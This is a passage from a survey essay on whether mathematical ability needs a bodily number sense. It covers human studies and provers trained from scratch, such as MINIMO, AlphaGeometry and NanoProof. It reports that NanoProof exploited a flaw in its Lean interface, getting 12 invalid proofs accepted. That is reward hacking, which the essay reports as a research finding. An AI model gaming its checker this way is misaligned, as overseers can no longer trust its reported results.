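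Everyone else in this research also had other sources of experience, so when someone did well without one source, another may have replaced it. No study has tested a person with no bodily experience, because no such person exists.

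## Whether the number sense supports advanced mathematics

Newborns and people born blind both have a number sense, so it needs neither sight nor long practice with objects. It could still be the foundation for the rest of mathematics. If people need this feeling for quantity to learn algebra, a machine prover might need a substitute for it. Alternatively, exact mathematics may come mainly from learned symbols, with the number sense helping a little or not at all.

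### How approximate number works

The standard model explains why people's accuracy in comparing two groups of dots depends on the ratio between the numbers. It treats the brain's estimate of a number n as a noisy measurement. The estimates are centred on n, and their standard deviation is w × n, so larger numbers get vaguer estimates. The factor w is the person's Weber fraction, and a smaller w means a sharper number sense. Someone who always picks the group with the larger estimate will be right with probability

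P(correct) = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w √(n₁² + n₂²)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Doubling both numbers doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction, so 16 against 32 is exactly as easy as 8 against 16.

Halberda, Mazzocco and Feigenson (2008) report in *Individual differences in non-verbal number acuity correlate with maths achievement* that the average adult has a Weber fraction of about 0.11. For 8 against 16, dividing the difference of 8 by 0.11 × √(8² + 16²), or about 2, gives z ≈ 4.1, so the adult should make one mistake in roughly 40,000 attempts. Real people do worse because their attention wanders. For 15 against 16, dividing the difference of 1 by about 2.4 gives z ≈ 0.41, so the adult should be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

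### The correlation with school mathematics

Halberda and his colleagues tested whether people with a sharper number sense are also better at mathematics. They showed 64 fourteen-year-olds mixed blue and yellow dots for a fifth of a second and asked which colour had more. The teenagers' Weber fractions varied widely, from about 0.12 to 0.57. According to the formula, a teenager with the highest fraction would choose the wrong colour more than a fifth of the time even when comparing 8 dots with 16.

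The same teenagers had taken mathematics tests since kindergarten, and those with a sharper number sense had done better every year. In third grade, a Weber fraction 0.1 higher went with a score about ten points lower, on tests where the average child scores 100. The number sense accounted for 12% to 33% of the variance in scores, depending on the year and the test. The relationship remained after controls for 16 other measures, including intelligence, working memory and reading.

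However, Halberda and colleagues measured the number sense only after nine years of school. Learning mathematics could have sharpened it, and they leave that possibility open.

Later estimates of the correlation are much lower. In a meta-analysis, Schneider and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of about 0.24 between mathematical ability and skill at comparing groups of dots, or about 6% of the variance. The correlation was higher for comparing written numerals, at about 0.30. *Symbolic and Non-Symbolic Math Ability in Children* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies of children aged 2 to 13, also finds a low to moderate correlation, which does not change with age.

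Even this modest correlation may partly reflect children's self-control rather than their number sense. In some trials of a dot test, the group with fewer dots has larger ones, so a child has to resist the answer that first looks right. Gilmore, Attridge and colleagues (2013) argue in *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control, Not Non-Verbal Number Acuity* that the ability to resist such answers explains the correlation, since it also helps with school mathematics. Halberda's team controlled for one test of executive function, but a single test probably does not measure every aspect of a child's self-control.

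The evidence on whether mathematics sharpens the number sense is also mixed. University students of mathematics have a sharper number sense than business students, and humanities students do worse. *Fluency in symbolic arithmetic refines the approximate number system in parietal cortex* draws the conclusion in its title from brain scans of 38 children, taken at about age ten and again two years later. But in *Arithmetic Training Does Not Improve Approximate Number System Acuity*, six 45-minute sessions of arithmetic made people much better at arithmetic without changing their number sense. Years of schooling might sharpen the number sense even though six sessions did not, or people with a sharper number sense may be more likely to choose mathematics.

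### Training adults to add dots

If the number sense supports arithmetic, training it should improve arithmetic. In 2013 the psychologists Joonkoo Park and Elizabeth Brannon seemed to show that it does. Adults watched groups of 9 to 36 dots move behind a grey box or out from it, and added or subtracted them without counting. After six or ten 25-minute sessions, they had improved more at two- and three-digit sums than people who had practised other tasks. Park and Brannon replicated the effect in 2014, and a separate team did so in 2018.

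Szkudlarek, Park and Brannon (2021) then tried to find out why the training worked, but could not reproduce the benefit. *Failure to replicate the benefit of approximate arithmetic training* describes four experiments with 318 people. The first used only two training sessions and the second introduced a new comparison task, so these changes might explain why neither found a benefit. The last two followed the original procedure closely. In the final experiment, which had 111 participants, people who practised adding dots solved seven more problems than before, while people who had only compared dots solved ten more, a difference that could be due to chance.

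When the team combined these results with the original data, dot arithmetic had a clear advantage only over no training. The combined results were about seven times more likely if the type of training made no difference than if it did. Szkudlarek and her colleagues think the original samples were too small. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only when it finds a large effect, so small experiments that look successful tend to overestimate the effect. This explanation is convincing, particularly because both original researchers took part in the replication and used the same computer programs.

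These experiments are a poor test of whether a sharper number sense would help with mathematics, though, because practice at adding dots did not lower anyone's Weber fraction, even in the studies where it seemed to improve arithmetic. *A multilevel meta-analysis on the causal effect of approximate number system training* (2021) covers 11 studies with 754 participants and also finds little evidence that the training improved the number sense in general. The average benefit to symbolic mathematics was 0.11 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Correcting for the tendency of journals to publish successes reduces it to −0.04, with a very wide margin of error.

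Some experiments with children had better results. In *Effects of Non-Symbolic Approximate Number Practice on Symbolic Numerical Abilities*, Pakistani children who had just practised adding dots were faster at exact addition than children who had practised adding lines or comparing brightness, and no less accurate. But the experimenters had not tested the children's arithmetic beforehand, and the groups did not differ afterwards in how sharp their number sense was. A benefit that appears within minutes of practice could also be a warm-up effect. Researchers have to follow children into school to find out whether a better number sense helps them learn mathematics.

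### The preschool trials in Delhi

*Cognitive science in the field* (Dillon, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 1,540 children in 214 preschools in poor areas of Delhi. The team, which included Spelke and the economist Esther Duflo, randomly assigned each preschool to one of three groups. Children in the first group spent three hours a week for four months on games that exercised intuitive mathematics, such as sorting cards by which colour had more dots or finding the shape that did not belong. The second group played games with the same rules, but judged emotions or gaze direction in pictures of faces instead of comparing dots and shapes. The third group had ordinary preschool lessons.

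The table gives the mathematics group's advantage over children who had ordinary lessons, in standard deviations. The symbolic tests first covered number words, numerals and the names of shapes, and later the mathematics children learn in their first year at school.

| Time after the games ended | Intuitive mathematics | Symbolic mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 months | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 6 to 9 months | 0.29 | 0.03 |
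| 12 to 15 months | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Unlike most of the laboratory training, the games produced a lasting improvement in intuitive abilities, but the children who played them learned school mathematics no better than the others. Even the early symbolic gain may have come partly from playing games with an adult who knew numbers, because children whose games used faces did almost as well on the symbolic tests.

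The trial also shows that the correlations can be misleading. Among children who had ordinary lessons, those with better intuitive abilities also had better symbolic ones, as in the United States. But improving children's intuitive abilities did not produce a lasting improvement in their symbolic ones.

The trial does not rule out a small benefit. If the correlation of 0.24 arose entirely because the number sense improves mathematical ability, raising intuitive ability by 0.32 standard deviations should raise symbolic ability by roughly 0.24 × 0.32, or 0.08. That is within the margin of error around the final result, which runs from about −0.06 to 0.14. The correlation in Halberda's third-graders, about 0.57 on one test, would predict a gain of 0.18, and the trial is evidence against an effect that large. The calculation is rough, since the games trained geometry as well as number and the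 tests were different, but it suggests that the number sense has at most a minor influence on how well children learn arithmetic.

Dillon and her colleagues proposed connecting the games directly to words and numerals. *Cognitive Science at Scale* reports on two later trials of this idea. In the first, about 2,000 children in 231 preschool classrooms played games that paired intuitive number and geometry with the symbols and operations of school mathematics. They were better at mathematics immediately afterwards and remained better a year later. In the second, with more than 2,700 children in government schools, the games also worked when the regular teachers ran them.

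These results are good news for teachers, but they do not show how much practising intuition contributed, because the children also practised symbols. The same is true of *Number-line estimation training in preschoolers supports early mathematical development*, in which preschoolers learned to place numbers along a line. The research centre J-PAL is helping Indian states adopt the Delhi games. Its *Math Games Implementation Toolkit* (2025) credits all three Delhi trials with lasting gains in symbolic mathematics, but the first trial, the only one without symbols, produced no such gain, as J-PAL's *Every Child Counts (Math Games)* acknowledges.

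### Numbers without number words

To tell 100 dots from 101 with 99% accuracy without counting, a person would need a Weber fraction of 0.003, about 1/36 of the average adult's. Anyone who can count can tell them apart easily. Adults who have never learned to count therefore show what people can do with the number sense alone.

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon put out small sets of objects and asked adults among the Pirahã, who have no counting words, to put out the same number. They were accurate up to two or three. Beyond that their answers were approximate, and their errors grew in proportion to the number, as expected if they were using the number sense. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that Pirahã adults could match larger sets exactly when the objects stayed in view, by putting one object beside each object in the set, but made mistakes when the experimenter hid the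 first set. A later team found errors in another village even when the objects were visible, and suggested that people in the village Frank studied had been taught something about numbers. In all three studies, the Pirahã could not reliably remember an exact number above three.

The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have words for numbers up to about five, although they use "four" and "five" loosely. Pierre Pica, Dehaene and colleagues found in 2004 that they could compare large groups of dots, and even compare the sum of two groups with a third, about as well as French adults. Exact subtraction was much harder for them. The experimenters showed, for example, six dots going into a container and four coming out, and asked how many remained. The Mundurukú had a word for the answer, which was never more than two, but they made more mistakes as the starting number rose above three or four.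 This suggests that they had trouble keeping track of the exact quantity, not just naming the result.

Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues found in 2011 that people can have trouble with exact numbers even when they have a use for them. They studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who have only their own sign systems, known as homesigners. These adults live among people who count. They have jobs, handle money and hold up fingers to show how many things they mean. But for sets larger than three, the number of fingers was often only approximately right, and the homesigners also made mistakes when they had to match one visible set with another. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school but had learned to count in Spanish did not have this difficulty, so a lack of schooling does not explain it. Together with the results from the Pirahã, this supports Carey's view that exact number depends on a counting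 system.

The evidence for intuitions about geometry is stronger. Dehaene's Collège de France lecture *Le rôle de l'éducation et de l'expérience visuelle dans l'intuition géométrique* describes tests in which Mundurukú people looked for the odd one out among several figures. They were right 84% of the time when the difference concerned straight lines, right angles or parallels. Experimenters also described two villages on flat land, with a path from each to a third village, and asked what angle the paths would make there. On average, the answers made the triangle's three angles add up to 180°. When the land was a sphere, the participants correctly gave answers that made the total larger.

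Some of these intuitions are also wrong. On a sphere, any two straight paths meet if they continue far enough, because the straightest paths are circles around the whole globe. Yet 92% of Mundurukú adults and 62.5% of American adults said it was possible to turn one path so that it never met the other. Most people probably picture something like two lines of latitude, which never meet but are not both straight. Someone who reasons from an exact definition of "straight" can get the right answer even if it still looks wrong.

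### The brains of professional mathematicians

Arithmetic is a small part of mathematics, so the number sense might matter either more or less in advanced mathematics. In 2016, Amalric and Dehaene published brain scans of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities academics of similar standing. The participants judged spoken statements about mathematics and other subjects, of the same kinds that the team later used with blind mathematicians.

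Three main areas on both sides of the brain were more active when the mathematicians thought about mathematical statements than when they thought about statements on other topics. One was around the intraparietal sulcus, which also responds when people estimate numbers. Another was low on the side of the brain, and the third was towards the front. The pattern was similar for analysis, algebra, topology and geometry, and much the same areas responded when the mathematicians saw numerals or worked out seven minus three. The humanities academics did not show this pattern, presumably because they could not follow the mathematical statements.

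Statements about other subjects activated different areas in both groups, including parts of the temporal lobe that handle word meanings and general knowledge. Mathematical statements activated these areas much less. Further experiments found the same division for easy facts, such as a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), so difficulty alone does not explain it. Dehaene also reports a newer study of 26 adults and 15 adolescents that found a similar division between mathematics and common knowledge.

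The separation is good evidence that experts doing mathematics do not rely mainly on the brain's ordinary language system or on recalling facts about the world. It is much weaker evidence about how they became experts. All of them learned mathematics from teachers and books, so a mathematician may have needed the language areas to learn a theorem even if she no longer needs them to think about it.

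Dehaene takes the overlap with number areas as evidence that neuronal recycling extends to advanced mathematics, which would reuse the circuits for approximate number, space and time. The overlap fits this theory, but it would also fit several others:

- A scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing a huge number of neurons. Separate groups of neurons within the same block could handle dots and theorems.
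- The area could do a more general job that both tasks need, such as holding several items in mind and comparing them.
- Evolution or development may have put mathematics near the number sense without mathematics using it, as a new shop may open in an old bank without becoming a bank.

Scans taken at one time cannot distinguish between these possibilities. If understanding theorems depended on the circuits for approximate number, sharpening the number sense might be expected to improve at least simple arithmetic, but the Delhi trial found no lasting improvement. That result does not rule out dependence, because a moderately good number sense may be enough, as with finger awareness. No training study has tested how a child with no number sense at all would do in mathematics.

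### Why a machine could do without a number sense

Even researchers who consider the number sense important agree that it is not enough for advanced mathematics. In *Links between the intuitive sense of number and formal mathematics ability*, Feigenson, Libertus and Halberda (2013) argue that it is connected with mathematical ability, but they describe exact number as a separate, "linguistically mediated" system that people take years to master. Dehaene similarly thinks only humans attach symbols to their intuitions and combine the symbols into new ideas. Researchers disagree about how much the number sense contributes to what people do with symbols.

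Exact mathematics seems to require a learned system that distinguishes 24 from 25 and has a rule for getting from one to the other. The symbols in that system do not have to be words. A shepherd with no names for numbers can cut one notch for each sheep in the morning and use the notches in the evening to check that all of them have come back.

A machine can have such a system without a body. A prover's formal language already includes the successor operation, so the prover, unlike a child, does not have to work out what number words mean. If a machine turned out to need approximate number, it could probably learn that without a body too. Dehaene mentions a neural network that Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained in 2012 using only pictures of objects. It developed units that responded to the number of objects.

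The number sense may still help people notice errors and choose what to try. Anyone with a sense of size will suspect that 48 × 52 is not 25,000, and a mathematician may drop a conjecture because the quantities in it seem to grow at the wrong rate. A machine can often make the same check by calculating examples exactly. Whether it can find difficult proofs using only symbols and rules is a question about search that cannot be settled by studying people.

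## Machines that learn mathematics from rules alone

To test whether a machine can learn mathematics from rules alone, researchers can start it with random weights and let it learn only from a formal language, some axioms and its own attempts. Few researchers build such systems, because it is much easier to start from a language model already trained on a large part of the internet. The existing systems are small, so their successes are more informative than their failures.

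### How MINIMO learns

MINIMO, the prover that learns from its own conjectures, is a well-documented system of this kind. Poesia and colleagues gave it a network of about 8.5 million weights, while even a small language model now has about a billion. They trained it separately on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic and group theory. Each run had five rounds, and every round followed the same steps:

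1. The network writes 200 conjectures. A random network would normally write nonsense, so a program works out which symbols could come next in a well-formed statement, and the network chooses only among those. After "2 + 1 =", for example, it can continue with a number but not with "and".
2. The system searches for a proof of each conjecture. The search forms a tree in which every branch is a legal next step. The network estimates which steps are likely to lead to a proof, and the search concentrates on those. It gives up after expanding the tree 1,000 times.
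3. Most searches fail. At first the system proves only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, but a failed search often proves something else on the way. For example, the system may conjecture that 2 + 1 = 0 and, while working on the left-hand side, derive 2 + 1 = 3. The training procedure then relabels those steps as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3.
4. The system rates each proof by how unlikely the network was to choose its steps. It labels the least likely 10% "hard", the most likely half "trivial" and the rest "easy".
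5. The network trains on the proofs and the labelled statements. In the next round, the system asks it for hard conjectures.

The relabelling was essential because without it, the conjectures became easy in all three domains. In arithmetic, many of them had some irrelevant assumptions followed by the conclusion 0 = 0.

### What MINIMO proved

The table gives the number of steps in the proofs of MINIMO's own conjectures, leaving out the relabelled ones.

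| Domain | Average, first round | Average, last round | Longest, first round | Longest, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

Longer proofs do not necessarily mean better mathematics, so Poesia and colleagues also tested the system on theorems that people had chosen. Some came from a 1952 logic textbook by Stephen Kleene, and ten came from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean. The system did not train on these theorems, but it proved more of them as training went on.

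Only the network from the last round could prove that S(n) + m = S(n + m), the second of the three steps in the proof that a + b = b + a. The proof of this step uses induction on m, so the system had to choose the right variable as well as the right axiom. The main part of its proof took 12 steps, while a person needed seven.

This is a beginner's exercise, but it is more than a calculation because it covers infinitely many cases. A learner can therefore get at least this far in arithmetic without a body, a number sense or a natural language. This learner did have some help, because the file of axioms also contains hints on how to use them. One hint marks induction as a rule for working backwards from the goal, which a student would have to learn from a teacher or by practice.

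### Longer conjectures instead of deeper ones

In group theory, the conjecture that needed the longest proof was this:

for every g in the group, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Here e is the identity, the element that leaves every element unchanged when multiplied by it, and g⁻¹ is the element that undoes g. The left side therefore simplifies to e and the right side to (g⁻¹)², which is e by assumption. The conjecture takes nine steps to write but reduces to e = e, which was also one of the system's earliest conjectures.

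Students of group theory soon learn that the size of any subgroup of a finite group divides the size of the group (Lagrange's theorem). MINIMO could not have conjectured this, because it cannot add a definition of "subgroup" to those it starts with. Its axioms also require that the order of multiplication never matters, which excludes many important groups, such as the shuffles of a pack of cards.

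Poesia and colleagues attribute the lack of depth mainly to MINIMO not keeping the theorems it proves. It starts every proof from the axioms, and a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them. Suppose each theorem in a series uses the previous one twice. A prover that stores its results needs 20 short proofs to reach the 20th theorem, while one that stores nothing has to repeat the first proof 2¹⁹ times, more than half a million. With no lemmas to build on, MINIMO usually makes its conjectures harder by making them longer and more complicated.

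Storing every theorem would not work either, because MINIMO's search has to list every possible move at each step, and each stored theorem adds another move to the list. A prover that builds a theory therefore needs a way to choose which results to keep.

### A system that keeps its theorems

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, describe a system that makes this judgement in propositional logic. It starts with three axioms and one rule, modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. The arrow means "if … then". Two of the axioms are:

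- Axiom 1: A → (B → A)
- Axiom 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

Even the obvious statement A → A takes five moves:

1. A → ((B → A) → A), from axiom 1.
2. (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)), from axiom 2.
3. (A → (B → A)) → (A → A), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2.
4. A → (B → A), from axiom 1.
5. A → A, by modus ponens from lines 4 and 3.

The system searches up to seven moves ahead. As in MINIMO, any theorem it reaches becomes training data, even if it was aiming for a different one. After a period of training, it turns some of its theorems into new moves. It first discards special cases, such as (A → B) → (A → B), which is only A → A again. Then it ranks the rest by the estimated chance that the network could prove them again,

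(m + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is the number of attempts and m the number of successes. One success in eight attempts gives 0.2. The system keeps the theorems with the lowest scores, because a result that was hard to find again saves the most work as a lemma.

By the end, the system had stored 38 theorems and discovered tens of thousands, including nine of 30 problems based on Kleene's textbook. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general model from 2025, solved about seven of the 30 on its highest setting. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the system made more than a million searches in all. GPT-5 solved more problems when its prompt included the lemmas, which is better evidence of their value. One lemma that helped was axiom 2 with an irrelevant extra assumption, which a person would probably not have thought worth recording.

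Keeping lemmas clearly helps in propositional logic, but this is a very easy test because a computer can settle any statement by checking every combination of true and false. No method can settle every statement in arithmetic, and Ota and colleagues leave richer systems to future work.

### Conjectures that make a proof work

Some conjectures are useful because they complete a proof. In *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, Gauthier and Urban (2025) trained a network to find such conjectures for proofs by induction. They used 16,197 problems based on the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The task in each problem is to prove that two programs, one short and one fast, always produce the same numbers.

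One problem concerns the sequence 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9 and so on. The short program triples a number by adding three copies of it. The fast one multiplies it by a second number, which it sets to 3 at the start. A direct proof by induction that the programs produce the same sequence gets stuck, because each step relies on the second number still being 3. Once the prover has the conjecture that this number never changes, it can easily prove both the conjecture and that the programs match.

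The system begins with randomly chosen statements that hold for small numbers. Z3, a conventional prover, then has a fifth of a second to solve each problem using them. The network trains on the successes and proposes new statements, and the cycle repeats. The system eventually solved 5,565 problems, compared with 2,265 for three standard provers given a minute per problem.

Those provers are a weak comparison, because they had no special help with induction. Gauthier and Urban also wrote rules by hand for choosing what to prove by induction, and together these rules solved 5,079 problems. The network's contribution is the 1,272 problems it solved that the handwritten rules did not. It needed no text for this, but people had compiled the encyclopedia from sequences that interested them.

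### Olympiad geometry

In 2024, AlphaGeometry showed that a network trained without human examples could contribute to much harder proofs. Google DeepMind trained the network from scratch on about 100 million generated theorems. A program generated random symbolic figures, and a deduction engine derived everything it could about them. For each conclusion, the program worked back to find which parts of the figure the proof had used. Some of these were points that did not appear in the conclusion, and the network learned to supply them.

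For example, in a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, adding the midpoint D of BC helps prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The three sides of triangle ABD then equal the corresponding sides of triangle ACD, so their angles match. The engine can make this deduction but cannot introduce D. When it gets stuck, the network suggests a point and the engine tries again.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated them into its formal language. The best earlier program had solved 10, and an average gold medallist would solve about 26. This is the best single result against the strong bodily account, under which geometry should depend heavily on sight and movement.

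But the network may have mattered less than it seemed. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a program with no neural network that solves 28 of the same 30 problems. Even adding points at random was enough to reach silver-medal level. Olympiad geometry has only a few kinds of fact, such as equal angles and points on a common circle, so an engine can derive many consequences quickly. Most of mathematics isn't like this, so success in geometry is weak evidence about other fields.

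Geometry programs have continued to improve. *MechGeo* (2026) presents a system that has verified Lean proofs of 43 past IMO problems and of a geometry problem from the 2026 olympiad. It translates figures into equations, then splits the equations into smaller groups. For one 2008 problem, this replaced 16 equations in 22 unknowns with several systems of at most 10 unknowns each.

The system also translates problems from ordinary language into Lean, but experts had to correct 14 of the 43 statements before the prover could prove them. The prover can reveal some such mistakes itself. In another set of 14 problems, it found counterexamples to two statements that failed to exclude special cases.

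### Word problems without the world

School math problems usually describe a situation, so they seem to need at least a little knowledge of the world. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), Tian Ye and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on generated problems that need none. The problems are about things like the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. They define each quantity in terms of others and include some quantities that are irrelevant to the question. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, as a clock does at 12, which keeps the numbers small. The hard part is working out what to calculate and in what order.

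The model trained on problems that took up to 21 operations and solved almost all new problems of that size. It also solved most of the longer test problems, which took up to 32 operations. There are far too many possible solutions for it to have memorised them, so it had probably learned a general method. The researchers examined its internal activity and found that it had usually identified the quantities it needed before it wrote the first step.

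A model can therefore learn to reason in many steps without training on general text. But these problems contain everything the model needs, so "backpack" could be replaced with a made-up word. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out the kind of fact a pupil has to know for an ordinary school problem, such as that a burning candle gets shorter.

### The largest recent prover without general pretraining

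Provers for Lean work on a much wider range of mathematics. People have written few formal proofs for them to learn from, a shortage that the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls a major challenge. Most developers therefore start from a general language model. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) started from random weights instead, and their prover appears to be the largest openly documented one of 2026 built this way. It has a billion weights, over 100 times as many as MINIMO.

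NanoProof, however, did not learn from rules alone. It first trained on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text about mathematics and code. It then learned from 258,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs, and finally practised on about 97,000 problems that software had translated into Lean. The prover is narrow, but the web text probably gave it some knowledge of the world. Kripner and Straka consider the training before the practice stage necessary, because even producing valid and varied proof steps is hard for an untrained network.

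NanoProof solved 50.8% of a standard test of olympiad and undergraduate problems, with 16 attempts at each. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, report 79.9% on the same test for Reaper-1, a prover with a similar type of search that started from a general language model. It is tempting to treat the difference as the value of general text, but the two systems differ in many other ways:

| | NanoProof | Reaper-1 |
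|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Starting point | Random weights | A general language model |
| Attempts at each problem | 16 | 32 |
| Search steps in each attempt | 512 | 8,192 |
| Separate network to find relevant theorems | No | Yes |

Reaper-1's reinforcement learning alone also used about four times as much computing power as NanoProof's entire training and testing. Any of these advantages could explain part of the gap.

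NanoProof's proofs can be very roundabout. It took 30 steps to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), and a program that removes unnecessary steps cut the proof to three. In one run, this program shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step.

The prover also found 12 invalid proofs that its interface to Lean accepted because the interface did not check every step fully. Lean itself rejects them, and Kripner and Straka have since fixed the problem. The prover did not need to understand the software, because its search counted any proof the interface accepted. A system can therefore exploit mistakes in its own small environment without knowledge of the wider world.

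### When self-play expands the set of proved theorems

In self-play, one part of a system invents problems that another part can only just solve, and both improve. MINIMO starts this process from random weights, while STP (Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, 2025) starts from a pretrained language model. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to drift towards a few topics, even when the starting examples are varied.

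Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out when such a process keeps expanding. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them if any prover that can prove one has a similar chance of proving the other. They then make four main assumptions:

- The system starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows.
- After training on a set of theorems, the prover can reliably prove all but a small share ε of them.
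- If it can reliably prove a theorem, it has a reasonable chance of proving the linked ones.
- The conjecturer can list the theorems linked to any given theorem.

In each round, the conjecturer moves from known theorems to linked ones at random, and the prover trains on those it can prove. Progress depends on how many links lead out of the known region. Chen and Li require a number κ such that, for every finite set of theorems,

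total links of the theorems in the set ≤ κ × links that lead out of the set,

where a link between two theorems in the set counts once for each. If this holds and ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the prover can prove after t rounds grows at least in proportion to

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ.

Suppose the theorems form a single line. However many consecutive theorems the prover has proved, only two links lead from them to unproved ones, so no fixed κ is large enough and the guarantee fails. Suppose instead that each theorem has three links and the network branches like a tree. A connected set of n theorems has 3n links, counted theorem by theorem, and n + 2 lead out of the set, so κ = 3 is enough. If ε is 1%, the formula guarantees growth of about 10% per round.

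Nobody has shown that the theorems of a real subject are linked in this way. The assumption about starting theorems also matters. Chen and Li's example is a collection of elementary-school problems, which somebody would have to provide. MINIMO could find its own first theorems because its three domains are so simple that a nearly random search sometimes succeeds. In a richer subject, that search might find very little.

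Exponential growth in the number of theorems proved can also be worthless, because a prover could achieve it by learning to do ever longer sums, without a new idea. Chen and Li therefore suggest counting the theorems that lie within a few links of what the prover already knows. Six known theorems spread over two areas would then usually count for more than six in one area. They design a conjecturer that favours this variety, which should reduce repetition but would not ensure that the new areas are worth exploring.

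### Choosing worthwhile theorems

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a theorem is interesting. One way around this is to imitate the theorems people have chosen to write. LeanConjecturer gives a general language model files from Lean's main library and prompts it to write similar theorems with slight changes. From 40 files it produced 12,289 conjectures, of which 3,776 were well formed, new to the library and too hard for a simple automatic prover. Some of these may be false, and the tests do not measure whether they are interesting. The conjectures resemble human mathematics because they are based on theorems written by people.

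Broad training does not automatically make a model good at deciding what to prove, either. In *Conjecturing*, Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) asked models to turn problems into formal statements that included the answer. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model now well out of date, included the answer correctly 79% of the time when it was given the answer and 27% when it had to work it out. Newer models are far better at mathematics, but finding the right statement is still a separate task from proving it.

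The systems trained from scratch also depend on human choices, though to very different degrees.

| System | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| MINIMO | Axioms, definitions and hints about how to use the rules |
| The system of Ota and colleagues | Axioms and a test for which theorems to keep |
| The system of Gauthier and Urban | Problems, a language for conjectures and a conventional prover |
| AlphaGeometry | Ways to construct figures, a deduction engine and translated test problems |
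| The word-problem model | A problem generator and a format for solutions |
| NanoProof | Mathematical text, human-written proofs and practice problems |

Even a problem generator can rely heavily on human judgement about what makes a good problem. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) generates geometry problems to train language models, but its designers restrict the goals to those common in olympiads, such as showing that points lie on one circle.

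This dependence need not be a serious weakness for the safety proposals. A prover that only answers people's questions does not have to know which theorems matter to them, but it must find useful lemmas, since a hard proof may need far more of them than people could supply. Usefulness is easier to measure than interest, because we can check whether a lemma shortens other proofs. The experiments in propositional logic and induction show that small systems can learn to find such lemmas without training on general text, but nobody has yet shown this for research mathematics.

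## What general language adds to mathematical ability

A prover that can learn without general text might still do much better with it. Leaving it out removes facts about the world, practice with long, structured sequences, and a great deal of mathematics explained in ordinary language. Only the facts about the world, especially those about people, are a problem for safety, so it matters which of these improves the prover's mathematics.

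### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng and colleagues measured what language contributes by teaching networks arithmetic without the number zero. Each training problem combined two to four single digits with plus and minus signs, as in 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. Zero was never one of those digits or the whole answer, but the networks learned to write the symbol 0 because it appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. All the test problems used zero as a number, as in 3 − 3 = 0 or 4 + 9 − 5 + 0 = 8.

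The experiment compared four networks. Two began learning arithmetic from random weights, one with 0.8 million weights and the other with 124 million, the size of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The other two were also the size of GPT-2 but had first learned to predict English from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text. One trained on the original text, and the other on a version from which the researchers had tried to remove all arithmetic. They turned numbers below a million into words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent", then discarded documents that still contained mathematical symbols such as + or =, which left 45% of the documents.

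All four networks learned the arithmetic they trained on, but none could extend it to zero. Two public models with a billion weights each also failed. Their pretraining included plenty of arithmetic, but the researchers replaced the digits and signs with new symbols, so the models had to learn what the symbols meant from the training problems.

The team then hid each of the other digits in turn from a network trained on the filtered text. The network performed best with 4, 5 or 6 hidden and worst with 0, 9 or 1 hidden. A digit in the middle of the range has neighbours on both sides, and the network tended to treat the missing digit as one of them. In one run without the digit 5, about 80% of its errors on test problems containing a 5 matched the answers it would have got by reading the 5 as a 6. Zero has no single digit below it, and when the right answer was 0, the most common mistake was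 −1. Part of the difficulty with zero therefore probably comes from its place at the end of the range rather than from the idea of nothing.

When 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, the network trained on filtered text solved more than 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples (95% confidence interval, 41% to 56%) to do as well as a network of the same size without language training.

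This is weaker support than it appears for Carey's view that words can serve as placeholders for ideas a learner does not yet have, because the filtered text still contained plenty about number. It kept words such as "three" and "zero", sentences about having nothing left, and dates and times in common formats. A network could learn from such text that "four" comes between "three" and "five", but it had almost no way to learn that the symbol 0 meant the same as the word "zero". Its failure without examples therefore does not show that it lacked the idea of zero. The networks also had to answer at once, whereas current models write out intermediate steps.

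The comparison also does not show that the meaning of the text was what helped. A network that can predict English has some knowledge of the world, but it has also practiced relating each symbol to earlier ones. It could get the same kind of practice from meaningless sequences.

### Practice on meaningless sequences

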